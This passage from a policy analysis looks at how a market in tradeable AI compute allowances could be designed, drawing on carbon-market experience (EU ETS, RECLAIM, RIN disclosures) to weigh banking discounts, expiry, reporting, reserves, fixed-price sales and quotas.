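A regulator could offset the growing power of banked allowances by reducing the compute they cover over time. If algorithms improve by a factor of *g* each year, an allowance banked for *t* years would cover 1/*g*ᵗ of its original FLOP.

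In the earlier example with threefold improvement, developers that banked half their allowances for two years did 20 units of work in total, compared with 13 if they banked nothing. With the discount, the half-unit banked in the first year shrinks to a ninth of its size by the third year, and the half-unit banked in the second year shrinks to a third. The developers therefore do 11 units of work in the third year instead of 18, and their total is 0.5 + 1.5 + 11 = 13, the same as without banking.

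The discount would be wrong whenever the estimate of *g* was wrong. If algorithms improved only twofold, an allowance banked for a year would permit two-thirds as much work as it did at first. The larger problem is that the discount would shrink developers' reserves. A developer that kept 20 allowances in case a run failed would have fewer than seven a year later, so it would be more likely to need a rival's help in an emergency.

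Complete expiry is simpler but harsher, as seen in 2007, when EU allowances became worthless. RECLAIM softened expiry by issuing permits in two overlapping cycles and letting facilities on one cycle use permits from the other. Holland and Moore found that facilities did this for a considerable share of their permits between 1994 and 2006. In their model, the overlap in permits affects the outcome but the overlap in surrender dates does not, although their statistical tests of the model were inconclusive.

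A compute regulator could let half of its allowances expire in December and half in June. A developer whose run failed in November could then repeat it with allowances valid until June. A cap on power, like Bornstein and Bedi's, would not need staggered expiry dates.

### Early reports, late publication

To keep developers from hiding their plans by delaying delivery, the regulator could require them to report every agreement to buy or sell allowances within a day of making it, including the price and the delivery date. The rule would cost developers little because they would already have these records. The main risk is that the reported information could leak.

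Deciding what to publish is harder. EPA lists on its website the companies whose RIN holdings pass its threshold, according to Crowell & Moring. For compute allowances, a 3% threshold would keep every frontier developer on the list permanently, so nobody would learn anything new from it. Publishing the exact size of their holdings would reveal a lot, but mostly to their rivals.

EU financial regulation requires partial disclosure. Since 2018, weekly reports have shown the total futures positions of each type of trader without naming companies. Biais and colleagues used these reports to show that emitters buy what financial firms sell. But totals reveal more about each company when there are few companies. If only two developers were buying, each could subtract its own purchases from the total and learn exactly what the other had bought.

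A regulator could publish total compute use and auction prices every month. It could publish individual trades about a year later, when the training runs they were for had probably finished. Small firms would still know less than large developers, but they would have a reliable auction price, and researchers would get trading records sooner than they do in the EU.

### A reserve that adjusts the supply

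None of these rules would help much if the cap were far too loose or too tight. The EU deals with this through its market stability reserve. When too many unused allowances are in circulation, the EU auctions fewer and puts the rest in the reserve, and it releases some when there are too few. A formula sets these changes, so traders can predict them and politicians don't have to agree on each one.

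Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled any allowances in the reserve above 400 million. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reports that it has cancelled more than 3 billion. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed to stop cancelling them, partly because of high energy prices. Parliament and the member states agreed in October to keep cancelling them, but only above 700 million. If the reserve held 900 million allowances, the EU would cancel 200 million instead of 500 million and keep the extra 300 million for possible shortages in the late 2030s and early 2040s.

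Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. The member states' representative had already promised to accept the text. The old threshold applies until the decision comes into force.

If a compute reserve counted unused allowances, the regulator could easily misjudge why they were unused. In the earlier example with 100 allowances and chips for only 90 units of computing, ten allowances go unused because chips are scarce, not because the cap is too loose. If the regulator withdrew those ten, developers would face a shortage of allowances as soon as the missing chips arrived.

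The reserve could respond to the price instead. In the EU's second carbon market, which will cover buildings and road transport from 2028, the reserve can release 40 million allowances if the price rises above €45 a tonne in 2020 money (The Brussels Times, *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*, 2026).

In a small market, a developer could trigger such a release on purpose. Suppose allowances cost €50 million and the regulator will issue 20 more if one sells for over €60 million. In the earlier example, 20 more would lower the price to €40 million. A developer that needed 30 allowances could pay €61 million for one and save €10 million on each of the other 29. Basing the trigger on the average price from several months of auctions would make this more expensive. But the regulator would still issue more allowances just when developers most wanted to train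 larger models, which makes sense for a cap on energy but defeats the purpose of a cap on capability.

A cap meant to limit capability would work better if it tightened as algorithms improved. Every six months, evaluators could measure how many FLOP the best known method needs to reach a fixed test score. If that number fell by half, the regulator would issue half as many new allowances. However, developers would have a reason to keep their best methods secret, so the measurements would lag behind actual progress.

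Such abrupt cuts would also expose developers to financial risk. Biais and colleagues conclude that when firms can't fully insure themselves against changes in the cap, the regulator should adjust it less in response to new information about harm than it would if they could. This makes sense for carbon, which does its damage slowly. But a regulator that had just discovered a dangerous AI capability might give developers' financial risk less weight.

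### Selling at a fixed price, or not trading at all

A regulator could do without a secondary market by selling unlimited allowances at a fixed price. A firm could buy on the last day at the same price, so nobody could overcharge late buyers or profit from knowing the future price. The regulator also wouldn't have to forecast demand.

A fixed price would not cap total compute, though. In the earlier example, developers use 100 units of compute at a price of €50 million. If each unit became twice as valuable, they would use 150 units at the same price. Under a cap of 100, they would still use 100, and the price would rise to €100 million. Carbon taxes work the same way as a fixed price and have reduced emissions, but a fixed price would be a poor way to guarantee that AI developers stay below a set amount of compute.

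A small supply of allowances at a fixed price could still usefully supplement a cap. If a developer facing a deadline could buy allowances for up to 5% of its yearly needs from the regulator at €60 million each, a rival couldn't charge it €80 million for them. To protect the cap over time, the regulator could deduct those allowances from the developer's next allocation or from the next year's auctions. China's carbon market similarly let power companies with large shortfalls borrow from their next allocation.

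The other way to avoid a market is to give each developer a quota that it can't sell, but this could waste a lot of computing. In the earlier example, a large developer has 80 allowances and a group of small ones has 20, although each side would use 50 in a competitive market. The waste comes to €900 million without trading and €100 million with it, so even a badly distorted market is far better than no market in this example. Quotas of 50 for each side would have wasted nothing, but developers grow at such different rates that those quotas would soon be out of date.

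A regulator might accept the waste if the danger came mainly from the largest training run. But developers might still trade indirectly. One could buy a smaller company for its quota, or pay a rival with unused quota to train a model on its behalf. A tradeable scheme with a ceiling on each developer's use would also limit the largest run, and would waste less.

Regular auctions and confidential reporting look most promising for a market of a few large developers, because neither depends on a rival's willingness to sell. The other rules mostly solve problems that small firms have, or solve one problem for large firms but create another.

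| Problem | Rule | Evidence | Likely failure with a few large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush before the deadline | Staggered dates | Model of the EU market; RECLAIM had two cycles | Each date may have one known buyer |
| Large yearly shortfalls | Monthly surrender | EPA proposed quarterly compliance but didn't adopt it | Developers short of cash have to pay sooner |
| Common deadline | Surrender before each run | None | Chips wait while sellers bargain |
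| Rivals unwilling to sell | Regular auctions | EU auctions since 2013 | Developers bid for less to lower the price |
| Small firms stay out or buy late | Automatic purchases | Model of lower access costs in the EU | Little use to large developers |
| No neutral seller | Banks, with position limits | Banks supply EU operators; EPA didn't adopt limits for RINs | Too little trade to attract many banks |
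| Hoarding | Ceilings on holdings | EPA's 3% disclosure threshold | A low ceiling restricts use, and a high one permits hoarding |
| Banked allowances gain power | Discounting or expiry | EU pilot phase; RECLAIM's overlapping permits | Developers lose their reserves |
| Hidden plans and hoards | Early reports, late publication | EU position reports; RIN disclosures | Leaks, or totals that reveal a rival's trades |
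| Cap too loose or too tight | Automatic reserve | EU has cancelled over 3 billion allowances | Developers can influence the trigger |
| Squeezes on late buyers | Sales at a fixed price | Carbon taxes | Total use can keep growing |
| One developer collects the allowances | Quotas without trading | None for compute | Quotas go out of date, and mergers get around them |
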